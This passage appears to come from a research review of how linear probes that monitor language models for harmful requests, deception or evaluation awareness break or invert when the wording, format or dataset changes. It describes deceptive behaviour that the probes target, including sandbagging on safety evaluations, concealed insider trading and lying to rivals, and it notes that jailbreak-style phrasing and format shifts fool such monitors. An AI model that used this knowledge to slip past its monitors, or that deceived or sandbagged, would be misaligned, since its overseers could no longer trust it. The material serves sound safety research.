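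Sim and Park also measured how far apart the classes were at each of the later layers. They divided the absolute gap between the average scores by the square root of the summed variances, which gives the absolute value of the quantity inside Φ. When the hard benchmarks were held out, the class-mean separation was 1.06 on the training benchmarks and 0.95 on the held-out one. The separation for fitted boundaries fell from 2.80 to 0.85.

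This overstates how much of the loss came from the change of benchmark, because logistic regression can fit its own training examples very closely. The best single-layer fitted probe had an AUROC of 0.941 on new prompts from the training benchmarks, which corresponds to a separation of about 1.6, so much of the fall from 2.80 was probably ordinary overfitting. The measure is also unsigned, so a layer whose ranking had reversed would still appear well separated. However, none of the final probes inverted, and their lowest AUROC across every model, method and held-out benchmark was 0.60.

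*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) reports an advantage for fitted directions. The study tested 15 chat models on 2,248 requests whose wording suggested the wrong class, such as harmful requests with a persuasive justification and harmless requests with violent-sounding words. It started from Latent Guard, an existing monitor that takes a prompt's activations at the last token of the user's instruction and compares them with the harmful and harmless averages at every layer.

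With 2,000 training examples per class, Latent Guard had a median AUROC of 0.65. Projecting onto the class-mean direction at a single well-chosen layer raised this to 0.741, and learning the direction by logistic regression raised it further to 0.806. The first gain came from changing how the monitor read the activations, and the second from changing the probe's weights.

The learned direction moved away from the class-mean direction as the training data grew. On the 200 prompts of the original Latent Guard recipe, the two were nearly identical, with a cosine of 0.999. The cosine was 0.975 with 100 curated examples per class and 0.32 with 2,000. More curated data sometimes made the class-mean direction worse. At the last token before the reply, its AUROC fell from 0.811 to 0.736.

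Differences in training data probably explain much of the difference between these two studies. In the largest set that Mishra and colleagues used, 1,573 of the 2,000 harmless examples came from tests for excessive refusal, which consist largely of harmless requests that sound harmful. Such examples weaken the link between alarming style and the harmful label. They also make style vary more within the harmless class, which only a fitted direction accounts for.

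In the content-and-style example, suppose half of the harmless training requests are now as blunt as the harmful ones. The average style difference falls from 3 to 1.5, so the class-mean direction becomes (1, 1.5). Fisher's formula reduces the style weight further, to about 0.7, because style has become a noisy feature. Both probes are now harder to invert. The original probe inverted when the style difference in the target data fell below −0.33, whereas the class-mean probe now inverts below −0.67 and the fitted probe below −1.42.

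Sim and Park, by contrast, trained on a mixture of existing benchmarks, each with its own sources and conventions. A fitted boundary can depend on small, reliable differences specific to that mixture, which disappear on a new benchmark. Some of their benchmarks did include harmless prompts that sound harmful, and the two studies also differed in their test data and in how they combined layers. Neither study varied only the share of harmless prompts that sound harmful, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

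With equal numbers of examples in each class, logistic regression approaches the difference of means as regularization, a penalty that keeps its weights small, gets stronger. Mishra and colleagues found that every penalty they tried gave a cross-validated AUROC of about 1 with 100 examples per class. The strongest one produced a direction almost identical to the class-mean direction, with a cosine of at least 0.999. When penalties tie like this and the strongest is chosen, the results a paper reports for "logistic regression" can effectively be results for class means.

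Choosing the penalty by accuracy on familiar data can also favour the wrong probe. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) examines probes trained on one language model and used on another, varying a setting that moves the probe smoothly from Fisher's direction to the difference of means. On all four main tasks, transfer improved steadily as the probe approached the difference of means. On TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, the last step towards the difference of means lowered AUROC on the original model from 0.93 to 0.87 but raised it on the new model from 0.81 to 0.82. A researcher validating only on the original model would have rejected that step. However, this shift is between models and may not behave like a shift between datasets.

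Llorente-Saguer found no such trade-off for harm probes on 12 small models. With 100 examples per class, a direction optimized for AUROC was at least as good as the class-mean direction on every combination of held-out harmful and harmless sources. The optimization started from the class-mean direction and ended only 9° away on average, so the two probes could differ only slightly.

Neither class means nor logistic regression is clearly better for probing other concepts either. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, class means beat logistic regression by an average of 0.07 AUROC on terse clinical notes, the register furthest from the textbook prose used in training. The gap was small on the other registers. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) tested deception probes on two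 unfamiliar datasets. Logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.722 using the average over tokens and 0.571 using the last token, while a class-mean probe on the last token scored 0.696. The choice of tokens therefore changed logistic regression's score by 0.151, compared with a gap of 0.026 between its better version and class means.

A probe built from class means can still score below chance. Yen found that a difference-of-means probe for conflicts between a text and a model's memory had AUROCs from 0.19 to 0.92 on new data, depending on the layer and the comparison. Its scores varied as widely as those of logistic regression, and scores from random directions varied almost as widely on the same data.

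## Words and phrasings that stand in for harm

A spurious correlate is a property that goes with the label in the training data but is not what the label means. If the harmful requests in a collection mention bombs and the harmless ones mention recipes, the word "bomb" predicts the label perfectly. Yet a history student may well use the word, and someone who wants to build a bomb can avoid it. A common explanation for the failures of harm probes is that they rely on correlates of this kind, such as alarming words and stock phrasings. The argument has four steps:

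1. In the usual training collections, harmful and harmless prompts differ so much in wording that wording alone predicts the label.
2. A model's activations carry information about wording in a form that a weighted sum can pick up.
3. Fitting a probe rewards anything that separates the two groups, so the probe's weights come to depend partly on wording.
4. In other data, the same wording no longer goes with harm, and the probe makes mistakes.

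The last step alone explains only a worse ranking. For the ranking to reverse, wording that correlated with harm must instead predict harmlessness, as in the content-and-style example.

### How far word counts go

Wang and colleagues found that their probes missed most harmful prompts from unfamiliar collections, and ran three further studies to find out why. In the first, they trained naive Bayes classifiers, which use no language model. These classifiers count how often each word or short run of words occurs in harmful and harmless training prompts, then combine the counts as if words occurred independently. On held-out prompts from familiar collections, the classifiers were 84% to 100% accurate, usually above 95%, and nearly matched the probes.

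This is good evidence that wording predicts the label in these collections, but it is little evidence of what the probes use. Two nearly perfect classifiers will agree on almost every prompt, whatever each relies on. A person who understood every request would also score about as well as the word counter.

A comparison of layers supports the idea that probes can use wording encoded in activations. Wang and colleagues trained probes on the first layer of three models, where little processing has happened, and reached 94.2% to 97.9% accuracy on in-distribution data. Probes on the last layer reached about 99.5%. *harmfulness directions in olmo 1*, a forum post about an open language model, cautions that a high AUROC may reflect differences between datasets that are separable even before the model is trained.

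### Harmless requests in harmful sentence frames

In the second study, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something benign while preserving its grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They rewrote four collections of harmful prompts this way and tested probes on three models, with harmless training prompts from either of two sources. The probes flagged between 63% and 92% of the rewritten prompts as harmful.

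In the third study, GPT-4o paraphrased the rewritten prompts from two of the collections, keeping the harmless meaning but changing the phrasing and sentence structure. Most of the false alarms disappeared.

| Model | Source of prompts | Flagged after rewriting | Flagged after paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | AdvBench | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | HarmBench | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 79.4% | 4.0% |
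| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AdvBench | 73.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | HarmBench | 63.5% | 0.0% |

This is much stronger evidence of reliance on phrasing than the word counts, because the alarms persisted when the harm was gone and mostly stopped when the phrasing changed. However, the rewriting was less clean than the bread example suggests. GPT-4o's instructions were to choose replacements that sound or look like the original words, and they included "lauder clothes" for "launder money" as an example. A language model might process "lauder" as a misspelling of "launder", in which case its activations would still reflect the original request. Paraphrasing would tend to remove these apparent misspellings along with the sentence frame, so the frame may not explain the whole effect.

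The experiment also paraphrased only the harmless rewrites. Paraphrasing the harmful prompts in the same way would have shown whether the probes still flagged them, and so whether the probes respond to harm as well as phrasing or almost only to phrasing.

Wang and colleagues argue that the models understand harmfulness. When asked directly whether a prompt was safe, the three models were at least 96.5% accurate on two harmful and two harmless collections. But these were the original collections, which a classifier can also sort well using word counts. Asking the models about the rewritten prompts would have been a fairer test of whether the probes missed information the models had.

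None of these results shows an inversion. The probes were at least 98.6% accurate on the original prompts, so they generally flagged harmful originals more often than their harmless rewrites. The false alarms could be due entirely to a misplaced threshold.

The third study also used the alarming but safe prompts from XSTest, and Wang and colleagues report that the probes flagged 40% to 80% of them. By contrast, in *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) found that difference-of-means probes on five models flagged at most 1.2% of the same 250 prompts. Schwarz trained these probes on AdvBench and Alpaca and set each cut-off so that the probe flagged about 95% of a separate set of AdvBench prompts.

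A low false alarm rate on XSTest does not show that Schwarz's probes ignored words. Schwarz also trained two text-only classifiers on the same prompts, one using word frequencies and the other using the frequencies of short character sequences. They flagged only 4.8% and 0.8% of the safe XSTest prompts, respectively, even though they relied entirely on wording. The false alarm rate on XSTest evidently depends heavily on the training prompts and the cut-off.

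### Prompts that share their alarming words

A better test is to compare a probe with a word classifier on prompts whose words don't reveal the label. Tsatsos did this in the study of base models and their successors. XSTest matches each type of safe prompt with unsafe prompts that use the same alarming words, so "How can I kill a Python process?" is paired with "How can I kill a person?" Tsatsos held out each type in turn, along with its unsafe counterpart, and trained both classifiers on the rest. Neither could therefore succeed just by recognizing alarming words from training.

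The text-only classifiers used single words, word pairs, character sequences or prompt length, and the best used sequences of three to five characters. Tsatsos then trained both kinds of classifier on all of XSTest and tested them on OR-Bench.

| Classifier | AUROC on XSTest | AUROC on OR-Bench | Harmless OR-Bench prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 29% |
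| Probe, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 35% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5 14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 42% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5 32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 29% |
| Best text-only classifier | 0.728 | 0.640 | – |

On XSTest, the probes did clearly better on every held-out type in all four models, which is hard to explain if probes only count words. On OR-Bench, their advantage shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20, and for Llama the uncertainty ranges of the two classifiers overlapped.

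With the default cut-off of zero, the probes flagged as harmful 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful, but at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions. They caught 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm, and describes the OR-Bench result as a partial reproduction of Wang and colleagues' findings.

Training on XSTest probably helped these probes, because alarming words occur in both of its classes and so do little to distinguish them. Schwarz tested the harder case, in which a probe trains on AdvBench and Alpaca and then has to separate requests on the same topic. Language models wrote 450 pairs of requests, and Schwarz reviewed each pair by hand. The two requests in a pair have a similar form, but one asks for harmful help and the other for legitimate work such as analysis or moderation.

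On the main set of 70 pairs, the probes' AUROC was 0.701 to 0.860, down from at least 0.996 on AdvBench and XSTest. The text-only classifiers fell further, from 0.976 and 0.987 to 0.535 and 0.567. The probes had therefore learned something about harm beyond word frequencies, even though their training data was full of verbal cues. Depending on the model, the probes scored the harmful request above its partner in 58 to 65 of the 70 pairs.

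The probes were nearly unusable as filters on these prompts. The cut-offs that had caused almost no false alarms on XSTest caught at least 94% of the harmful requests, but also flagged 69% to 99% of their harmless partners (69 of 70 for Llama 3.1 8B). The pattern fits a probe that responds strongly to a dangerous topic and more weakly to what the user wants done about it. Other kinds of classifier trained on the same activations flagged at most 21% of the harmless partners, but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful requests.

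He and colleagues observe that token-by-token probes can become overly sensitive to technical terms and raise false alarms on professional questions about biology. But they also applied probes trained on base models to models fine-tuned to use character-level ciphers, which disguise the words of a text. These probes reached an AUROC of up to 0.9885, higher than a probe that depended only on familiar spellings would reach.

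### An AUROC below 0.10

*The Illusion of Intent* (ICML 2026) reports in its abstract that the AUROC of probes for malicious intent dropped from 1.0 to below 0.10 on several language models after the researchers removed highly predictive words. It presents this as evidence that the probes rely on surface features.

That is a near-complete reversal, and removing a cue should not cause one. In the content-and-style example, the probe stayed slightly above chance when it lost its spurious correlate. Something left in the prompts must have pushed the scores the wrong way.

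*Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, another ICML paper, tested how removing cues affects probes for sycophancy, bias and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points when the researchers filtered out text that revealed the behaviour, such as system prompts or the model's written reasoning. A probe that lost 38 points would have an AUROC of at most 0.62.

The abstract of *The Illusion of Intent* does not describe the prompts that remained after the ablation, so the cause of the reversal is uncertain. The probe may have had negative weights on some of the remaining words. Suppose a probe scores a prompt by adding up word weights, with 4 for "hack", −1 for "bank" and 0 for every other word. It could learn these weights if most training prompts about banks were harmless and the harmful ones nearly always contained "hack" too. "Hack a bank" then scores 3, and "Paint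 a fence" scores 0. Without "hack", the harmful prompt scores −1 and ranks below the harmless one. An AUROC below 0.10 would require most of the harmful prompts to contain remaining words with negative weights.

The ablation may also have damaged harmful prompts more than harmless ones. If most of the predictive words were in harmful prompts, deleting them would have reduced those prompts to fragments and left the harmless ones largely intact. The probe would then have been ranking fragments against intact text, and its training gives no reason to expect either to score higher.

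The ablated prompts may no longer have been harmful. Without its last word, "How to make a bomb" is just the beginning of a question. If the researchers kept the original labels for such fragments, the low AUROC would not show that the probe ranked harmful requests below harmless ones. Having people relabel the ablated prompts and running a word-count classifier on them would help narrow down the cause.

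### Training on prompts with shared vocabulary

*The Illusion of Intent* also proposes a remedy called Contrastive Intent Probing, which trains a probe on pairs of prompts that share vocabulary but differ in intent. The shared words therefore cannot help the probe tell the prompts apart. The abstract reports a substantial improvement over standard probes on adversarial pairs with the same vocabulary, but it gives no figures and calls the experiment a "preliminary pilot study", so this is weak evidence that the method would work on other kinds of prompts.

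Schwarz provides more detailed evidence that training on pairs can help. Probes trained on some of the 70 pairs and tested on others had an AUROC of 0.980 to 0.995 across the three models. On two other sets of pairs from the same project, their AUROC was 0.930 to 0.982.

However, word classifiers improved almost as much. After training on the same pairs, they reached an AUROC of about 0.95 on held-out pairs, up from 0.535 and 0.567. Adding activations to a text-only classifier did not measurably improve its predictions. The pairs evidently still contained verbal cues. Perhaps the legitimate requests often used words like "analyse" or "report", though Schwarz does not identify the cues. Matching prompts by topic keeps a probe from relying on topic words, but the probe can still learn the words that distinguish the requested actions.

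Training on harmless prompts that sound alarming has a similar limitation. Mishra and colleagues' larger training sets contained many such prompts. They also tested their probes on ordinary instructions that a language model had made to sound violent or criminal by changing a word or two. One was a request for four synonyms for "happy" that "I can murder in my essay's opening paragraph". The original Latent Guard monitor, whose training data included few such prompts, flagged this request on Llama 3 8B.

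More training mostly removed the probes' sensitivity to alarming words. When the researchers set the cut-off using only alarming harmless prompts, a linear probe caught far more harmful requests than the models' own refusals did at the same false alarm rate. But the probe was still sensitive to the phrasing typical of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's refusals. At the same cut-off, it flagged 59% of harmless prompts with this kind of elaborate wrapping, while the models refused only 4% of them. One such prompt asked about Stephen Hawking's contributions to science inside a fictitious system upgrade.

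Research on prompt-injection probes suggests matching harmful examples as well. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) studies probes for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. For each attack that used special formatting, the researchers added an otherwise identical copy without the injected instructions. They also added plain-text attacks, so that formatting alone would not predict the label. A probe trained without the plain-text attacks performed similarly overall but caught fewer plain-text attacks. For harm probes, the equivalent would be to add harmful requests in bland language and harmless requests in alarming language.

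### When the words point the other way

There is strong evidence, from several models and kinds of probe, that harm probes rely partly on wording, but much weaker evidence that wording makes them invert. Wording would cause inversion only if the target data paired alarming language with harmless requests and bland language with harmful ones, and if this reversal outweighed the rest of the probe's signal.

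A word classifier trained on the same prompts as the probe offers a rough check on the first condition. If its AUROC on the target data is above 0.5, the words that went with harm in training still tend to go with harm there. This was true in all three studies that tested both a word classifier and a probe on difficult prompts. The best text-only classifier had an AUROC of 0.640 on the OR-Bench prompts that Tsatsos used, and the two that Schwarz trained on AdvBench and Alpaca had 0.535 and 0.567 on the main set of pairs. None of the probes inverted on these prompts, as one would expect if wording had become less informative but its association with harm had not reversed.

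The test set of Mishra and colleagues came closest to the right conditions, because its designers reworded requests to look like the wrong class. Even so, a word classifier with 2,000 training examples per class had an AUROC of 0.75, and Latent Guard in its original form stayed between 0.54 and 0.71 on all 15 models, above the chance level of 0.5. Rewording a request does not necessarily remove its telltale vocabulary. One harmful request sounded respectable because it claimed that "effective fraud prevention" required an understanding of how people create fraudulent documents, but it still contained the language of fraud. The AUROC scores are also averages over a mixture of prompts, so they could conceal an inversion between particular groups, such as politely justified harmful requests and harmless ones about murdering synonyms.

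Wang and colleagues could have run a more direct test with the prompts they had. Some were harmless prompts written in the sentence frames of one harmful collection, and probes trained on that collection usually flagged them. Others were harmful prompts from other collections, phrased differently, of a kind the probes often missed. Scoring both groups with a single probe would show whether familiar phrasing can make harmless requests score higher than harmful ones. The published rates are not enough to tell, because they come from probes with different training data and reflect only which prompts crossed the cut-off.

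## Style and format differences between datasets

A style confound is a spurious correlate in a text's form, such as its register, layout, language or length. The word "bomb" is a content cue, because it relates to the subject of a request. But if every harmless training example is a multiple-choice question and every harmful one is a chat message, the letters A to D in front of the answer options predict the label perfectly, even though they have nothing to do with harm.

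A format change can invert a probe's ranking only if harmful and harmless items differ in form within the target data, and that difference lowers the harmful items' scores relative to the harmless ones. If the new format lowers every score equally, the ranking is unchanged and only the threshold fails.

### From role-play to sandbagging

The clearest reversals between datasets come from probes for deception, not harm. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research tried two training sets on Llama 3.3 70B. One contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and the other consisted of responses to simple role-play scenarios. They then tested the probes in more realistic settings, where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on safety evaluations (sandbagging), and found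 AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. With a cut-off that flagged 1% of unrelated chats, the probe detected 95% to 99% of deceptive responses, but the researchers considered it too weak to be a robust defence.

An August 2026 test on five smaller open models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, had very different results. For each model, it trained one logistic regression probe on each of Apollo's role-play, insider-trading and sandbagging datasets. On held-out examples from the same dataset, the probes' average AUROC was 0.88 to 0.91, depending on the model. When each probe was tested on the other two datasets, the average across all 30 tests was 0.468.

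That average hides a strong reversal. Probes trained on role-play and tested on sandbagging had AUROCs of 0.157 to 0.273 across the five models, with standard errors of at most 0.016, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The other 25 tests averaged about 0.52.

The role-play data is free dialogue and the sandbagging data is multiple-choice, and this change of format may contribute to the inversion. It cannot alone explain why the deceptive sandbagging responses ranked below the honest ones, because both are multiple-choice, so the two must also differ in some way besides format.

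The source of the questions may explain the inversion. Most of the honest responses answer questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and most of the deceptive ones answer questions from WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. In a follow-up with 912 of the responses, only 21 deceptive ones answered MMLU questions and only 29 honest ones answered WMDP questions. A classifier that used only the source would have an AUROC of 0.946. If the role-play probes score text about dangerous science lower than text about ordinary school subjects, they would rank most deceptive responses below most honest ones. That would be a confound of content rather than style. The difference in source could also explain why probes trained on the sandbagging data scored 0.99 to 1.00 even in the smallest model. Whether the role-play probes respond to the source is unknown.

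The follow-up also tested the effect of the responses' form, using Llama 3.2 3B. It replaced each sandbagging response with a fixed sentence that gave only the selected answer, and kept the original label. The test covered two kinds of probe, one that averaged activations over the whole response and one that averaged them over only the last four tokens.

| Tokens averaged | AUROC, original responses | AUROC, fixed sentence |
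|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 |

Replacing the responses with a fixed sentence removed most of the reversal for the whole-response probe, so their wording evidently mattered. The choice of tokens mattered too, because the last-four-token probe did not invert on the original responses, although the replacement pushed it below chance. In earlier runs, removing only the formatting tags from the responses had not helped, and on Gemma 2 9B the fixed sentence barely changed the whole-response result. The fixed sentence is also an imperfect control because it deleted the reasoning that got a response labeled "deceptive", so it may have removed the deception along with the style.

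Both experiments reused responses written by Llama 3.3 70B. The smaller models only read this text, so they weren't deceiving anyone themselves. The results therefore don't contradict Apollo's findings on the 70B model, and they cannot show whether a probe would invert on a small model's own lies.

In *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by testing probes on responses that Gemma 2 9B had generated itself. Their baseline probe followed Apollo's instruction-based recipe, in which each training example presented a factual statement as the reply of a model told to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person. The probe had an AUROC of 0.984 on a dataset where the model was explicitly told to lie, but only 0.518 on sandbagging and 0.374 on one part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict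 what they believe.

Below-chance rankings can therefore occur on a model's own responses too, though this case was milder and its cause may not be style. Natarajan and colleagues argue that deception comes in different kinds and that a probe should be trained for the kind its users worry about. When they used training instructions about lying under pressure, the AUROC on the same part of MASK rose to 0.697. This figure is somewhat inflated, because they tried all their probes on each dataset and reported the best. But in a separate comparison of 2,000 probes, the wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the facts used in training and 0.6% for the choice of tokens.

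The small effect of token choice is surprising because changing the token moved the AUROC from 0.221 to 0.577 in the August follow-up. The experiments used different training data and compared different tokens, so a choice that hardly matters in one setup may still determine the probe's sign in another.

### Swapping the format between classes

Collecting all four combinations of label and format is a more controlled way to look for a style confound. Devbunova (2026) did this in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* for probes meant to detect whether a model is being tested. Researchers usually train such probes on benchmark questions labelled "evaluation" and ordinary chat requests labelled "deployment", so format predicts the label perfectly.

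Devbunova trained logistic regression probes on Llama 3.1 8B with this usual contrast, using 1,076 length-matched prompts per class. For the missing combinations, she had a language model rewrite chat requests as benchmark questions and took the opening lines of conversations from MuTual, a test of dialogue reasoning. The table shows how often the probe at one layer classified each kind of prompt as evaluation. Probes at other layers gave nearly the same results.

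| | Benchmark format | Free-form |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 98.8% | 0.0% |
| Deployment | 94.5% | 0.0% |

The probe's output depended almost entirely on format. It looked excellent on the two combinations of prompt type and format it was trained on. On the other two, it flagged none of the evaluation prompts and 94.5% of the deployment prompts, so its AUROC there was at most about 0.055. This nearly perfect inversion follows directly from swapping the formats of the two classes.

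The rigid template, rather than the tone, seems to have been responsible. When Devbunova had the chat requests rewritten in an academic tone but left them free-form, the probe still classified almost none of them as evaluation. Some of the first benchmark-style rewrites mistakenly included an answer. Removing the answers raised the share flagged as evaluation from 55–70% to 94–95%, presumably because the prompts then looked more like real benchmark questions.

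The probe's ranking is reversed relative to the labels, but this is a little less dramatic than the AUROC suggests, because the labels are partly based on where a prompt came from rather than on anything the model could detect. The first line of a MuTual conversation doesn't reveal that it comes from a test, while a chat request rewritten with four answer options looks very much like a test. A person asked to spot tests might well rank these prompts as the probe does.

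Training on all four combinations largely fixed the problem. The new probe flagged 98.5% of the benchmark-style evaluation prompts and 100% of the free-form ones, compared with 7.2% and 0% of the deployment prompts in those formats, respectively. The probe could no longer tell evaluation from deployment by format alone. However, because the test prompts came from the same four collections as the training prompts, it could still have learned to recognize MuTual, whose opening lines differ from chat requests in many ways besides their label.

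Luo and colleagues' encoding test applies similar logic to harm detection, but it uses their attention-based detector instead of a linear probe on activations. The detector seemed to work when they encoded only the harmful prompts, but it fell to chance when they encoded both classes, as it also did on four other language models. A statistic that measures how evenly a text uses its different characters beat the detector on the first test. With neither class encoded, the statistic's AUROC was only 0.513, so it detects encoding and carries almost no information about harm.

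Encoding only one class created a style confound in the test data, which happened to make the detector look better. The same kind of confound could make a detector look worse if the style went with harmlessness, for example if software developers pasted in base64 data while attackers wrote plain English. Encoding only the harmless prompts would show whether the effect is large enough to reverse the ranking. Encoding both classes can show that a detector has lost its signal, but it removes the style difference that an inversion would require.

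### Tone and register

Differences in tone can also make a probe fail, though they are subtler than a multiple-choice template or a cipher. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tests deception probes on Gemma 3 models with 1B to 27B parameters. The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on clean data but collapsed under eight changes of style. Training on a mixture of styles, which was tested on the 4B and 27B models, brought the average AUROC back to between 0.979 and 0.983, even on styles that were not in the training data.

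The recovery after style-varied training is good evidence that the activations still carried the information and that the original probes had relied on something too narrow. Probes on larger models had at first seemed more fragile, but this difference also disappeared after style-varied training. However, a collapse does not necessarily mean that a probe inverted, and an average over several styles could combine rankings that survived with rankings that reversed.

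The paper instead gives a geometric explanation for why probes fail to transfer between domains of deception. It argues that the domains do not share a common direction. In its tests, a single dimension gave an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, while probes with five or more dimensions recovered the signal. The paper rejects the alternative explanation of a mismatch between layers, in which lies about facts would be clearest at one layer and lies told in a role-play at another, so a probe could have a useful direction but apply it at the wrong layer.

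The weak "single dimension" result applies only to the main axis along which the activations vary. It shows that the signal does not lie along that axis, but it does not rule out that a linear probe could capture it. A classifier that adds up five axes of variation still produces one direction. A logistic regression probe is also a weighted sum along one direction, and such probes scored at least 0.998 on clean data.

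The geometric explanation is also compatible with one based on style. Fitting a probe gives weight to whatever separates the training classes, so a style confound changes the direction the probe learns. Two probes trained on data with different confounds would point in different directions even if the model represented deception identically in both datasets. Finding that the directions differ therefore describes the failure but doesn't identify its cause.

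Another experiment directly compared the effects of register (request or statement) and content (harmful or harmless) in nine open models with 82 million to 8 billion parameters. It used 20 sets of four sentences. Each set had a harmful and a harmless request, such as how to make a bomb or a candle, and a declarative version of each ("Candles are wax objects..."). The experiment projected every sentence onto a direction associated with refusal. Partial η², which measures how much of the variation in scores a factor explains once the effects of the other factors are set aside, averaged 0.638 for register and 0.083 for content. In 77% of the sets, the harmless version scored higher than the harmful one.

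That last figure is only weak evidence of an inversion. The direction was the first principal component of the differences between 15 pairs of phrases for refusing and complying, such as "I can't" and "Of course", whereas the standard method of Arditi and colleagues uses harmful and harmless requests. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, and reversing it here would make the harmful version score higher in 77% of sets. The evidence is weaker still because the interpretation offered for the result treats a high score as a sign that a text resembles an ordinary, helpful instruction, which means harmless requests should score higher.

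Register has a large effect regardless of the sign, and this is the more useful finding. Arditi and colleagues' method compares instructions with other instructions, so differences between commands and statements should mostly cancel out. If a developer instead took harmful examples from a list of commands and harmless ones from an encyclopedia, those differences would not cancel out, and the probe could score a harmful request phrased as a statement below a harmless command.

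### Tests that leave the confound in place

A probe can transfer to a new subject by relying on the format if the format stays the same. *Rift* (2026) trained deception probes on lies about one domain, such as geography, and tested them on another, such as science. On Qwen2.5 1.5B, all six transfers between domains had an AUROC of 1.000. But the same template distinguished the honest and deceptive examples in every domain, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template. It suggests a stricter test that trains on one format of deception and tests on another. The August 2026 experiment did roughly that, and its probes mostly failed.

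Authorship can also be a style confound. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues studied detectors that use embeddings (numerical summaries of a text) rather than the activations of the model that wrote it. Their detector caught 89% of sandbagging responses when the data mixed several models, but only 2% when the honest and deceptive responses came from the same model. It could also distinguish one model's honest responses from another's, so it had largely learned to identify which model wrote a response. The August 2026 experiment avoided this confound because a single model wrote all of its responses.

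The most extensive evidence on harm probes comes from *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), which combined 18 datasets of ordinary text, harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections, totaling 105,000 examples. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five contained only benign ones. In those eleven, any feature that identifies the dataset, such as an email header or a punctuation habit, is enough to predict the label.

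The datasets were easy to tell apart. A linear classifier identified the right one 89.1% of the time from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, and 96.6% of the time from the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into a large number of more interpretable features. A harm probe on the same model had an AUROC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, where every dataset contributes to both training and testing. The AUROC fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset in turn and pooled the results. For three other models, it fell from at least 0.998 to between 0.829 and 0.920.

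This is a substantial loss but not an inversion, and the results for individual datasets give little sign of one. On four of the six datasets with both classes, the Llama probe was more accurate than any classifier that gives every prompt the same label. That is possible only if it flagged a larger share of malicious prompts than of benign ones. Results on the malicious-only datasets cannot show whether a probe inverted, because there are no benign prompts for comparison. For example, recall on InjecAgent, a collection of prompt injections, was 98.9% with Llama 3.1 8B and 0% with Qwen 3.5 2B.

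Fomin also looked for individual features whose role depended on a particular dataset. He retrained the probe several times, leaving out one dataset each time, and compared every feature's new weight with its original one. He classed a feature as a shortcut if its weight changed sign or fell to less than half its original value in any of these runs. Of the 50 autoencoder features with the largest weights, 14 were shortcuts in Llama and 22 in Gemma 3 27B. A change of sign is especially relevant to inversion, because it means that a single dataset determines whether the feature counts as evidence of malice or of innocence.

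Yet removing the 14 Llama shortcuts changed the pooled AUROC by only 0.1 percentage points. Other features carried much the same information, and Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts caused the gap. Removing the 16 directions that best identified the datasets worsened overall performance on held-out datasets by 1.75 points. Recall rose by 21.4 points on LLMail, a collection of prompt injections in emails, and fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Some of the information that identifies a dataset apparently also helps detect attacks, so removing style from the activations can remove information about harm too.

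None of the seven remedies Fomin tried, including reweighting examples and balancing the classes, closed the gap. Style-varied training for deception probes and Devbunova's four-way design did succeed, probably because they added examples in which the same style occurred with both labels. Reweighting cannot do this when a dataset's prompts are all malicious, because the dataset has no harmless examples in that style to upweight.

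## Directions that carry more than one concept

Better training examples can in principle remove word cues and style confounds, because these come from the data. A probe can also invert because of how the model arranges its concepts. A polysemantic direction represents more than one concept, so higher values along it might correlate with "true" in one kind of sentence and with "false" in another. A probe that relies on such a direction and is trained on only one kind of sentence can invert on the other, even if its labels are correct and its training set contains no giveaway words.

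### Faults in the data and faults in the axis

If the fault is only in the data, the model also represents the intended concept along its own direction. A probe can find that direction once its training set includes examples in which either the concept or its correlate occurs without the other. If the model has only one direction for both, no linear probe can separate them, however the examples are labelled. A useful test is therefore to train a probe on examples where the two occur together and examples where they don't. If it then ranks both kinds correctly, a suitable direction was available and the original training data was not enough to identify it.

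*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a case of the first problem. Its models gave true answers to allies and false ones to rivals. A truth probe fitted only on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 on held-out rival trials, averaged over three training runs, while a probe fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 in all three. In the ally trials, the true answer was always the answer the model was supposed to give, so a truth probe and a probe for the prescribed answer would have the same labels and learn the same weights. In the rival trials, the prescribed answer was the false one, so an AUROC of 0.006 for truth is an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. The models still represented the truth on rival trials in a form that a linear probe could read, but the ally data did not distinguish it from the prescribed answer.

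### How negation reverses a truth probe

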